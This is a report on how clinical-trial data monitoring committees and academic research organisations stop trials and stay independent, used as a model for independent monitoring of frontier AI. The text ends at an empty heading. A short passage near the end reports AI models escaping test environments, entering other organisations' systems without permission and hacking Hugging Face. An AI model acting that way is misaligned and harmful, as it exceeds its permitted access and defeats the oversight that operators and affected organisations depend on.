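Few trials seem to have made any such arrangement. Only two of the charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined dealt with disagreements between the committee and the trial's sponsor or leaders, and both came from publicly funded trials. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the committee disband if it could not resolve the dispute, but barred its members from announcing what they had recommended. A charter for an AI monitor could name the mediator and set a deadline of a few days for an opinion. The institute challenged AstraZeneca's figure in less than a day, so a mediator would have come too late if the two sides had first needed to find and agree on one.

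## How is the decision to stop a trial made, and who makes it?

A DMC with good data still has to judge how large a difference between the groups justifies action. One of the first monitoring committees, which oversaw the American Coronary Drug Project, could easily have got this wrong. Three times in the trial's first 30 months, deaths among patients taking clofibrate, one of the drugs being tested, were low enough to count as a statistically significant benefit. The committee kept the trial going. DeMets and colleagues record that by the end, 25.5% of the clofibrate patients had died, against 25.4% of those on placebo.

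### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the pill in the invented heart trial has no effect on survival. Each death is then equally likely to come from either group. After 99 deaths, chance will typically produce a gap between the groups of about 9.95 deaths, the square root of 99. Statisticians divide the actual gap by this typical gap to get a standardised difference. For 61 deaths against 38, it is 23 divided by 9.95, or 2.31. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is 1.96, which the standardised difference will exceed, in one direction or the other, in 5% of trials of a useless drug.

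The 5% chance of a false alarm holds only if the committee looks at the data once. If it looks twice, and stops whenever the difference passes 1.96, the chance is about 8%. With five equally spaced looks it is about 14%. It would be 23% if each look used only new data, but it is lower because each look includes all the earlier data and so tends to give a similar result. The Coronary Drug Project's statisticians repeatedly compared five drug groups with placebo, and thought their chance of a spurious finding might be as high as 30% or 35%.

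### Setting the boundary

The remedy is to require more than 1.96, so that the chance of a false alarm across all the looks together is 5%. Suppose the data arrive in five equal batches. Let X₁ be the standardised difference in the first batch alone, X₂ in the second, and so on. After k batches, the standardised difference for all the data so far is

Zₖ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) / √k

If the drug does nothing, the Xs are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), so a computer can calculate how often at least one of the five Zs will pass a given set of thresholds. The statistician raises the thresholds until this happens in only 5% of such trials.

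Many sets of thresholds would work. Pocock's method, from 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed requiring the running total, X₁ + … + Xₖ, to pass a fixed value. This makes the threshold for Zₖ equal to 2.04 × √(5/k), which starts very high and then falls. The last column of the table gives their thresholds as p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

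| Look | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | p-value needed under O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

If the heart trial's 99 deaths had been counted by the second of five looks, a split of 61 to 38 would cross neither boundary. A split of 62 to 37 would cross Pocock's, but crossing O'Brien and Fleming's would take at least 66 to 33.

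A trial that Fleming and colleagues use for teaching shows why many committees prefer the boundary that is stricter early on. It compared two drugs in 467 people with HIV who could not take the standard treatment or were no longer helped by it. At the first look, in August 1991, 39 people in one group had developed AIDS or died, against 19 in the other. That is a standardised difference of about 2.6, enough to cross a Pocock boundary but far short of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary the trial was using. A year later the count was 130 in each group. Pocock's method also sets a higher threshold at the last look, 2.41 compared with 2.04 under O'Brien-Fleming.

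Both methods assume that the committee knows in advance how many times it will look, and when. In 1983 Lan and DeMets removed this restriction by treating the permitted risk of a false alarm as a budget to spend over the trial. Let t be the fraction of the planned information collected so far, usually the number of deaths divided by the number expected by the end. For a test in one direction only, with a total risk of α, a spending function that closely imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is

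α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z(α/2) / √t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of the normal distribution below x, and z(α/2) is the point with a share α/2 of the distribution above it. When t is 1, the formula gives α, so the committee has used the whole budget by the end.

In a trial with α = 0.025, the committee might first look at the data when half the information is in. The point with 0.0125 of the standard normal distribution above it is 2.24, and dividing that by √0.5 (0.707) gives 3.17. About 0.99924 of the distribution lies below 3.17, so the formula allows 2 − 2 × 0.99924, or about 0.0015, at this look. The committee can therefore recommend stopping for benefit only if the one-sided p-value is below 0.0015, which means a standardised difference above about 2.96. That leaves 0.0235 for later looks. By three-quarters of the information, the formula allows a total of 0.0097, so a look at that point could use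 about another 0.008.

A committee can therefore add a meeting without breaking its rules, although the guarantee weakens if it does so because the results look interesting. In a colon cancer trial that Fleming and colleagues describe, the plan was to review the data after every 125 deaths. The decisive review came at 301 deaths, between the second and third planned reviews, and the p-value of 0.003 was below the threshold of 0.005 for that point.

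### Harm and futility

FDA says in its draft guidance that ending a trial for harm should usually require less proof than ending it for benefit. If the committee is wrong about harm, the company loses a drug and future patients may lose a treatment, but more volunteers may die if it waits to be certain. The committee also has less need to persuade anyone, since doctors can't prescribe a drug that is not yet on sale. A Dutch-style cutoff can be quite simple. The surgical cancer trial described in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* ends after its first 80 patients if major complications are at least 20% more common with the experimental treatment.

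Requiring less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit risks stopping it for a harm that isn't real. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, reviews nine trials in which a treatment appeared to do harm, eight of which ended early. Most of the nine required as much evidence to stop for harm as for benefit. In one of the nine, a study of hormone therapy in women, deaths from heart disease were higher early on in the hormone group (p = 0.02). A looser rule might have stopped the trial then, but the committee voted to continue, and by the end the difference had disappeared.

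A committee can also advise stopping for futility, meaning that the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. In 1973, the Coronary Drug Project's statisticians calculated that for the lower dose of oestrogen to finish significantly ahead of placebo, only 1.5% of its remaining patients could die, against 6.4% of those on placebo. Nothing in the results made that plausible, and the trial dropped the drug. Statisticians now usually calculate conditional power, the probability of a positive final result given the data so far.

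Stopping a trial for futility saves money and spares patients a useless drug, but it can leave doctors unsure whether the drug works. Medical Xpress (2015) describes two trials of interferon for a progressive form of multiple sclerosis. One was stopped early for benefit, and the other was stopped in 1999 for futility. Doctors needed another large trial, which did not stop early, to settle whether interferon worked.

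### A stop for harm

In the 1980s many doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The irregular beats were associated with sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them, but nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in 1987 to compare these two drugs and a third, moricizine, with placebo. Its investigators planned to test only for benefit. The monitoring committee asked for stronger proof of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm.

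In September 1988 the committee saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. It chose not to learn which group was which, because these were only about 5% of the deaths it expected by the end. According to DeMets and colleagues, 19 against 3 would have crossed the boundary for harm. But hospitals had not yet reported some deaths. Including them would have made the count 22 against 10, which would not have crossed the boundary.

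By January the gap had widened, and the trial's coordinating centre alerted the funder. In a conference call on 2 March 1989, the committee learned which group was taking the drugs and asked staff to check the treatment codes and search for unreported deaths. By the time it met in mid-April, 56 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, 33 of them suddenly, compared with 22 on placebo, nine of them suddenly. The committee recommended dropping both drugs, and the funder heard the same day. The checks were sensible because the earlier count had changed so much, but they took six weeks, and patients kept taking the drugs in the meantime.

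The final count was 63 deaths and cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the two drugs, and 26 among 743 on placebo. Moricizine stayed in the trial because its early results were slightly favourable. In July 1991 the committee advised stopping the moricizine part too, for harm and futility. During the first two weeks of treatment, 15 patients on moricizine had died suddenly, against three on placebo, and the main comparison had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit.

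Even a clear result can be applied too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines later extended the warning to kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied.

### A hard case for benefit

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial gave 13,388 healthy women at raised risk of breast cancer either tamoxifen, an established treatment for the disease, or a placebo. Its committee had an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for breast cancer, and the results crossed it at three successive reviews. The figures come from DeMets and colleagues.

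| Review | Breast cancers on placebo | Breast cancers on tamoxifen | p-value | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | 89 | 45 | 0.00009 | 0.00014 |
| March 1997 | 124 | 65 | 0.000011 | 0.00015 |
| March 1998 | 154 | 85 | 0.000006 | 0.00017 |

The committee did not recommend stopping until the last of these. Its members had no real doubt that tamoxifen prevented breast cancer, but they knew it could cause blood clots and cancer of the womb lining. Most of the women would never have developed breast cancer, so even rare side effects mattered. If the trial stopped, women on placebo would probably start taking tamoxifen, and it would no longer be possible to compare long-term harms.

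The members had prepared for this conflict by voting on invented results. In one scenario, tamoxifen had crossed the boundary for breast cancer and every other outcome was as expected. Six of the nine members who took part voted to continue and three to stop. The committee then adopted a global index, which combined the differences in 11 outcomes, including strokes, hip fractures and deaths from other causes. Members would consider stopping for benefit if breast cancer crossed its boundary and the index also supported tamoxifen, for example with a score above 1.96. The score never reached 1.96. It was about 1.4 in 1997 and 1.45 in 1998, when the committee voted unanimously to stop. By then, more than half the women had been in the trial for at least four years. There had been 33 womb cancers on tamoxifen against 14 on placebo, and 17 clots in the lungs against six.

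Eckstein (2019), in *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data*, objects that the benefit was essentially beyond dispute for at least two years before the trial ended. Tamoxifen was already on the market, so women who knew the results could have asked their doctors for it instead of accepting a 50% chance of a placebo. More than 1,300 women joined after the results first crossed the boundary. The committee was reasonably cautious about side effects, which it had considered before the crossing, but its case for enrolling new volunteers is weaker, because they could not know that the main question had, in effect, been answered.

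Other committees have continued past a boundary. In 1992, a committee reviewed a trial of two drugs to prevent fungal infections in people with AIDS. Fluconazole was clearly ahead, with two serious infections against 14, but 37 patients taking it had died, against 27 on the other drug. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end the difference in deaths had narrowed to 98 against 89. DeMets and colleagues note that once the committee had passed its boundary, nobody knew what the next one should be.

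### Does stopping early exaggerate the benefit?

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to report larger effects than trials of the same treatment that run to the end. The heart trial shows why. If the pill really cuts deaths by a quarter, about 42 of 99 deaths would be among patients on the pill and 57 among those on placebo. The trial would cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the second look only if the split were 33 to 66 or wider. About one trial in 30 would cross it by luck, and its investigators would announce that the pill had at least halved deaths. A strict early boundary makes such stops rare, but it also means that those that occur can greatly exaggerate the treatment's effect.

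Critics of early stopping, according to Ellenberg's summary, add that smaller trials are less reliable and may not persuade doctors to change what they do. Some also distrust the motives for stopping. In I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009), Robert Harrington, then director of the Duke Clinical Research Institute, said that investors' eagerness for results can put pressure on investigators to stop and look at the data. Another doctor in the article thought sponsors were far less likely to compromise data monitoring than publication.

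Defenders of early stopping reply that the larger effects obviously result from stopping when results are good, that the bias is usually small, and that statisticians can correct for it. They also question the ethics of keeping patients on an inferior treatment to measure the benefit of a better one more precisely. The colon cancer trial supports them. When it stopped, 78 of the 304 patients given the drug combination had died, compared with 114 of the 315 given no drugs after surgery, so the proportion who had died was 29% lower with the drugs. After several more years of follow-up, the deaths had risen to 121 and 166, and the difference had narrowed to 24%. The early estimate was somewhat high, but the treatment worked. Researchers also redesigned the next trial so that no group went without drugs.

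An error of that size would hardly matter for a treatment with few drawbacks, because doctors would use the treatment anyway. It matters more for a drug like tamoxifen, where a smaller benefit might not outweigh the side effects. Future patients may also need evidence that the people in the trial don't need. When Pfizer and its DMC ended a trial of the cancer drug Sutent early, the chairman of an FDA advisory committee said the decision may have helped the patients on placebo but was a disservice to others with the disease, according to Pink Sheet's *ODAC Chairman Rebukes Pfizer, Data Monitoring Committee Over Sutent Trial Conduct* (2011).

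Ellenberg advises having this argument before the trial begins. A committee should follow the agreed boundary unless something unexpected casts doubt on the balance of benefit and risk. If members would not believe a result that crossed the boundary, they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start.

### The committee advises and the sponsor decides

The sponsor, or in some trials a steering committee, decides whether to follow the DMC's advice. DeMets and colleagues say that split votes are very common when a DMC considers ending a trial. In three of their nine cases of harm, a second committee gave its opinion before the final decision.

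Sponsors can also stop a trial without advice. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined the documents of 42 trials and found that the sponsor could end 23 of them for any reason. In a German trial of a heart procedure, described in *Repeat Ablation for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, the company funding the research withdrew its money because recruitment was slow. The trial had no DMC, and nobody had seen results by group.

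Companies will abandon expensive drugs when the evidence is unfavorable. In November 2026, Merck stopped three late-stage trials of a blood cancer drug it had acquired in a $2.7 billion takeover, after data from one of them suggested that the benefits might not outweigh the risks (Taylor, 2026, *Merck axes $2.7B BTK inhibitor program after seeing phase 3 data*). A company in that position has little to gain by continuing, since it would still have to convince a regulator.

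Regulators also give sponsors a reason to take a DMC's advice seriously. Under US rules, a sponsor that determines that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the trial within five working days and tell the FDA, the investigators and the ethics boards. The deadline starts only when the sponsor reaches that conclusion, so a sponsor could in theory disagree with its committee and continue the trial. But it must investigate a DMC's safety recommendation and report the finding to the FDA if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused serious, unexpected harm. The FDA can order a trial to halt, and it can ask for the committee's records after the trial. According to an FDA talk on its guidance, committees have in a few cases sent interim data directly to the agency.

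Ethics boards can withdraw their approval, and doctors can refuse to enrol more patients in a trial they no longer think is safe. A sponsor that overruled its committee would probably also have to explain that decision to journal editors when it tried to publish.

The threat of lawsuits is weaker than it looks. Eckstein searched for US cases claiming that a company or researcher should have disclosed or acted on interim data, and found that courts widely deferred to the practice of keeping such data from companies and researchers. That defence depends on not knowing the results, so a sponsor that had received written advice to stop a trial for harm could hardly rely on it.

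Advice to stop a trial because the treatment appears to work is easier to refuse. The FDA suggests that sponsors discuss such advice with the agency before acting on it, because a shortened trial may not provide enough evidence on safety or on how long the benefit lasts. A sponsor might reasonably continue the trial for that reason, as the tamoxifen committee itself did.

If a sponsor rejects advice to stop a trial for harm, nothing happens automatically. The DMC can argue its case or resign, but its members have usually promised confidentiality. In the surgical cancer trial, the steering committee must tell the ethics committee whenever it does not follow all of the DMC's advice. An AI monitor would need a similar arrangement, so that someone with power over the company learns when it rejects the monitor's advice.

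## What do university research organisations add, and have they stayed independent?

A DMC meets a few times a year and depends on others to run the trial. Academic research organisations (AROs) do much of the daily work, from recruiting hospitals to analysing results. AROs are medicine's closest equivalent to a large, permanent monitoring staff inside a university, so their record is some guide to whether a university can take a company's money and still report honestly on its product.

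### How an ARO earns its money

The largest ARO is the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI), part of Duke University's medical school. CenterWatch's *Insights from DCRI* (2015), a trade magazine profile, put its annual revenue at more than $200 million and its staff at 1,200. About 63% of its research funding came from industry and the rest from government. The institute has grown since then, and in 2026 it reports 400 studies under way.

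The university depends on this work too. According to the Duke Chronicle (2013), the student newspaper, companies gave Duke $215 million for research in 2011, almost twice as much as they gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the university that received the second most. At least three-quarters of Duke's money paid for clinical trials at the Duke institute.

Companies could hire a commercial contractor instead of a university institute. *Corporate Research at Duke* (McKinney, 2015) names experienced faculty and an independent perspective as the main attractions of Duke's institute. James Siedow, then Duke's vice provost for research, told the Chronicle that a company finds it easier to deal with a rigorous trial that fails than with a fudged one that leads to lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to pay for independence, though probably a weaker one when they doubt their own drug.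 Ross McKinney, who chaired Duke's conflict-of-interest committee, told the same newspaper that he worried most about researchers who favour a company's product to win more of its money.

Duke's main protection is a rule, described in McKinney's slides, that the institute must hold a complete data set for its trials and be able to analyse it and publish from it. According to CenterWatch, no company may review or approve the institute's manuscripts. But the slides list a 30-day review among the issues in Duke's corporate research, so some companies apparently do see papers in advance.

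The division of work varies by trial. In one trial for Bristol-Myers Squibb, the company and the Duke institute both ran the main analyses. RE-LY tested a blood thinner at 951 centres in 44 countries. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim funded the trial, but the Population Health Research Institute in Hamilton, Canada, managed the database and did the main analyses itself. An academic body can therefore keep control of the data even in a very large company-funded trial.

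### How commercial contractors differ

Commercial contractors do much of the same work, often faster. In *Improving academic leadership and oversight in large industry-sponsored clinical trials*, Goldenberg, Spyropoulos and colleagues (2011) explain that when a company uses only a contractor, the trial usually has a steering committee of academics, but the committee relies on the contractor's and the sponsor's systems and cannot check the statistics independently. An academic research organisation (ARO) has statisticians who can check them.

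Goldenberg's group includes two executives of a commercial contractor and two leaders of a Colorado ARO. It concedes that AROs struggle to complete large trials efficiently. Few AROs offer the full range of services, and companies doubt that academics can keep to commercial deadlines. The group therefore proposes that the contractor manage the hospitals and the data, while the ARO oversees the trial's committees, monitors safety, verifies the statistical findings and writes the papers. The ARO would work for many companies, so that it did not depend too heavily on any one client.

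Under this plan, the ARO would check figures from a database that somebody else manages. If the contractor's staff had recorded a heart attack as chest pain, the ARO's statisticians could repeat every calculation correctly and still miss the error. An ARO with many clients can risk annoying one of them, but it still depends on the drug industry as a whole.

The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), a non-profit that calls itself an academic research organisation, asks for more. An independent committee approves each study. EORTC or an equivalent academic body manages the database, and EORTC controls access to the data on the trial's main outcomes. EORTC is also responsible for the main statistical analysis and publishes the results whether or not they favour the drug. These principles apply even when a company pays for the whole trial and is its legal sponsor.

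| Arrangement | Who manages the data | Who does the main analysis | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contractor with academic steering committee | Contractor | Contractor or sponsor | Varies by contract |
| Split proposed by Goldenberg and colleagues | Contractor | Contractor and sponsor, with the ARO verifying | ARO writes the papers |
| Duke institute | Duke must hold a complete data set | Duke, sometimes alongside the company | Duke, without company approval |
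| EORTC | EORTC or an equivalent academic body | EORTC | EORTC, whatever the result |

The last two rows describe what the organisations say they require, and a stated policy is weaker evidence than a signed contract.

### What medical schools signed

In October 2001, the editors of leading medical journals tightened their guidelines. They now expected academic authors to have access to all of a trial's data, control publication and take a full part in the design. Between November 2001 and January 2002, researchers at Duke surveyed 108 US medical schools about their contracts for industry-sponsored trials (Duke Health, *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence*, 2002).

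At the median school, only 1% of contracts for trials at several hospitals gave authors access to all the data. About 40% addressed who controlled the text of the resulting paper, fewer than 1% guaranteed publication, and only 1% required a data monitoring committee.

The schools had signed many of these contracts before the guidelines came out, so the survey is better evidence of normal practice than of defiance of the new standard. Access to the full data was much more common when a school coordinated the whole trial, but even then only 50% of contracts gave it, compared with 1% overall. A school that only enrols patients usually sees just its own patients' records, which are too few to show whether a drug works. A coordinating school has more bargaining power because the company needs it to run the trial.

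The Duke institute funded the survey and could benefit from a finding that other universities accepted weak contracts. But the results aren't favourable to coordinating centres like the institute itself, and later studies by other researchers found similar problems.

### Who handled the data in published trials

Contracts are usually secret, but *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, has required authors to submit their trial plans since 2002. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) compared these plans with the published papers. Its main sample was 69 trials from 2008 and 2009 that companies had fully funded and helped to manage or analyse. All 69 papers had academic authors.

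Academics alone entered the data in one of the trials and analysed it in two. In 40 trials, the sponsor or its contractor analysed the data without academic involvement. At least 40 trial plans gave the sponsor access to the data as it accumulated, in two cases because the sponsor had a seat on the data monitoring committee.

The published papers often hid the sponsor's role. In four trials, the trial plan gave the analysis to the sponsor or a contractor alone, while the paper credited academics with doing some or all of it. Lundh's group also examined 12 company-funded trials that looked fully independent, and found signs of the sponsor's influence in eight of them. Four of those papers said that the sponsor had not been involved in the writing, although the plan gave the sponsor a role in writing, reviewing or approving the text.

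A trial plan records what people intended to do, and academics may sometimes have done more than it required. The plans also left many tasks unassigned. Even so, readers could not tell from a professor's name on one of these papers whether the professor had worked with the data.

*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) took a larger and more recent sample of 200 company-funded trials, published in leading general medical journals between 2014 and 2017, and also surveyed the academics. Of these trials, 173 had at least one company employee as an author. The company took part in the data analysis in 146 trials, and academic authors did in 79. Academics did everything without the company or a contractor in only eight trials, and in four of those the lead academic had other financial ties to the company.

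The researchers then wrote to the lead academic on each trial, and 80 answered their questions. Twenty-nine of them said academics had the final say on the design. Most (67) were still working with the company or would do so again, while nine reported disagreements with it and three said it had delayed publication.

Sixty-three of the 80 said they had access to the entire data set, apparently a large improvement on the 2002 survey, but the answers suggest that respondents meant different things by access. One academic had seen all the data but could not use the database, so the company ran whatever analyses he or she requested. In five trials, the paper credited the lead academic with access that he or she denied having. In 17 of the 80 trials, the published paper did not disclose that company or contractor staff had worked on the design, analysis or writing.

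The 120 academics who did not answer may have had worse or better experiences. Rasmussen and Lundh (2018), in *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, add that a few had declined because they now worked full time for industry.

Both studies counted anyone from a university, hospital or clinic as an academic. Many of them probably joined a company's trial as individuals, not through an ARO. The results are therefore poor evidence about a body like the Duke institute, which has its own database and statisticians. They are better evidence about what a company can get by adding a few professors to a project it controls, as an AI company could do by forming an academic advisory panel.

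### JAMA's attempt to require an academic analysis

Journals can press companies for better terms because companies want to publish in them. From 2005 to 2013, the American journal *JAMA* and its sister journals required a statistician at an academic institution to independently analyse the raw data from industry-sponsored trials. According to *What Constitutes an Independent Statistical Analysis?* (Abraham, Ahn and colleagues, 2018), companies submitted fewer papers as a result, and *JAMA* dropped the rule. Other major journals did not have to adopt the rule, so a company that disliked it could publish elsewhere.

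Abraham's group examined 190 drug trials published in 2013 and found that 17 still reported an "independent statistical analysis". The statistician worked at an academic institution in 13 of these trials and had the full data set in 11, but only seven trials met both conditions. The statistician led the analysis in eight trials, and in others checked the sponsor's work or simply helped.

It is also unclear how much the practice affected results. Ten of the 17 trials (59%) favoured the drug, compared with 71% of the others. With so few trials, chance could easily explain the gap. The case for independent analysis rests more on the problems it allows people to catch than on proof that it changes the average result.

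### ROCKET AF

The Duke institute's own work as an ARO later came under suspicion over a trial called ROCKET AF. The trial compared rivaroxaban, a blood thinner sold as Xarelto, with the older drug warfarin in more than 14,000 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Johnson & Johnson and Bayer sponsored the trial. The Duke institute coordinated it, managed the database and did the main analyses independently of the companies. In 2011 the FDA approved rivaroxaban for these patients, relying mainly on the trial's results.

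Warfarin is difficult to dose because too little leaves a patient at risk of clots and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors therefore measure how slowly the blood clots, using a score called the INR, and adjust the dose. The trial's target was an INR between 2 and 3, which hospitals measured with a portable device.

In December 2014 a recall notice warned that the device could give falsely low readings. A doctor who saw a low reading might raise the dose of warfarin and cause a bleed. That bleed would count against warfarin and make rivaroxaban look safer than it was. *Drug Problems*, a series by the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that the FDA had issued two warning letters about the device before the trial began.

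Duke's researchers published a reanalysis in February 2016. Healio's *Efficacy, safety outcomes in ROCKET AF unaffected by device malfunction* (2016) explains that the recall notice had linked the false readings to certain medical conditions, including abnormal red blood cell levels. The researchers compared outcomes for patients with and without those conditions, and concluded that the fault had no significant clinical effect.

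The researchers left out more direct evidence. A central laboratory had also tested patients' blood at weeks 12 and 24 of the trial, so they could have compared its readings with the device's. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the reanalysis, and its editor said he had not known the laboratory data existed, according to CBS News' *Did heart drug makers withhold data from leading medical journal?*. The journal added that it did not believe the researchers had withheld information. Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen said it had no part in the reanalysis.

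The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had meanwhile asked Bayer for the comparison. According to POGO, the device put 2,801 readings within the target range at week 12, but the laboratory found that 965 of them, about a third, were actually too high. Doctors would have thought those patients' doses were right when their blood was too thin. The EMA nevertheless concluded that the errors had only a marginal effect on the trial's results and did not change the balance of benefit and risk.

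Duke's team used the laboratory data in a second reanalysis that July, *Point-of-Care Warfarin Monitoring in the ROCKET AF Trial* (Patel, Hellkamp and Fox, 2016), which had paired readings for 87% of the patients. They found that the errors were unrelated to the conditions in the recall notice, which undermined the method of their first reply. They then excluded every patient whose two readings differed by more than an international standard allows.

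| Outcome, per 100 patients per year | Rivaroxaban | Warfarin | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.06 (0.78 to 1.45) |
| Major or other clinically relevant bleeding | 11.36 | 12.42 | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |

Among the patients who remained, rivaroxaban was still no worse than warfarin at preventing strokes, within the trial's set margin, and it did not cause clearly more bleeding. The team also pointed out that warfarin patients with mismatched readings had more strokes and more bleeding. Overdosing would explain the bleeding but not the strokes, so these patients may have been sicker.

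The check was far from complete, because the paired readings were only 6% of all the device tests, and the authors accepted that a full answer would require pairs from throughout the trial. Their standard for a mismatch was also fairly loose. By that standard, 13% of the warfarin patients' samples were mismatched at one or other of the two visits, but in more than a third of all pairs the device's reading put the patient in too low a treatment range. Some patients with misleading readings therefore probably stayed in the analysis.

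The FDA (2016) did its own analyses and concluded in October that the device had affected strokes and bleeding only minimally. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the LIGHT trial's steering committee, had voted against rivaroxaban on an FDA advisory panel. He told the *New York Times* that nobody could say what would have happened with an accurate device. Both positions are reasonable, because two regulators found no sign that the fault changed the overall assessment of the drug, and no later analysis can show what doses doctors would have chosen.

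Duke's first reply is the more worrying part of this case for a university monitor. The institute had the data and the right to publish, yet it began with an indirect test and omitted the direct one. This could have happened without company pressure, because the team was examining a trial it had run, and an embarrassing answer would have hurt Duke as well as the sponsors. MDedge reports that the lead author, Manesh Patel, had also received support from the sponsors in connection with the trial, and from eight other drug and device companies.

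Outsiders could not repeat the work. Harlan Krumholz, a professor of medicine at Yale, asked Bayer to release the trial's data, but Bayer replied that its data-sharing commitment covered only medicines approved since January 2014.

### Which contract terms matter more than the university's name

The most important contract term gives the university its own complete copy of the data, updated while the work is in progress. An academic who has to ask the company for each analysis can check only what the company agrees to run. The contract should also let the university's own statisticians do the main analysis, since Lundh's group found that companies or their contractors usually did it even when professors were listed as authors.

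The right to publish comes next. A sponsor may need a few weeks to check for confidential information or errors, but should not be able to veto the text or delay it indefinitely. EORTC's promise to publish every result, favourable or not, is useful because it removes the suspicion that unfavourable results are being withheld.

ROCKET AF suggests that agreements should let a university pass the data to an unconnected team when someone questions the university's own work. Neither Duke's rules nor EORTC's principles seem to include this right. An AI monitor that had approved a deployment would be badly placed to investigate whether it had missed a danger.

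Universities have to be willing to refuse contracts without these terms. *Funder involved in all aspects of most industry-funded clinical trials* (Medical Xpress, 2018) quotes Rasmussen and Lundh advising academics to turn down work when a company demands control of the data or the reporting. Kevin Schulman, who led the 2002 survey, thought medical schools would need to insist on better terms as a group. *JAMA*'s experience supports him, because companies could avoid a strict journal by choosing a more lenient one. An AI company could do the same with universities unless several agreed on minimum terms before any of them negotiated.

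## Who monitors frontier AI deployments today, and what part do universities play?

The companies that build frontier models do most of the monitoring. Government institutes and non-profit groups test some of the models, often before release. In September 2026, six companies promised to let an outside assessor check their safety controls, and they have until the end of December to hire one.

### The White House accord

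On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which reports from December call SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

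The accord followed several incidents, all during testing, in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The companies promised four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that track what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and the risk that a model breaks into computer systems by itself. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

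A DMC reviews deaths and side effects itself, whereas the outside assessor under the accord judges only whether the company's own controls work. That is closer to auditing than to monitoring, although an assessor could hardly judge the controls without seeing some of what they had caught or missed. The assessor reports to the company's directors, much as a DMC advises the sponsor. But a drug regulator can ask for the DMC's records afterwards, and AI companies have no equivalent regulator in the United States.

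Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and said outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. Months later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That history strengthens the case for outside assessors, because internal controls depend on managers listening to their staff.

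The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published a timetable that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
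| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External assessor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so some may start work without definite standards to measure the company against. The auditors also have no deadline. A board committee that meets in January will probably have little from its auditor to discuss.

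The accord also doesn't specify who counts as an independent assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it sets no qualifications, does not define independence and has no rule for conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that left out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring her business, but she is right about the gap. Even with FDA guidance, trial sponsors largely decide for themselves what counts as a conflict, and the accord gives AI companies less guidance than that.

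The companies may end up writing the missing rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike the planned AI body, FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule it.

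### What the law requires

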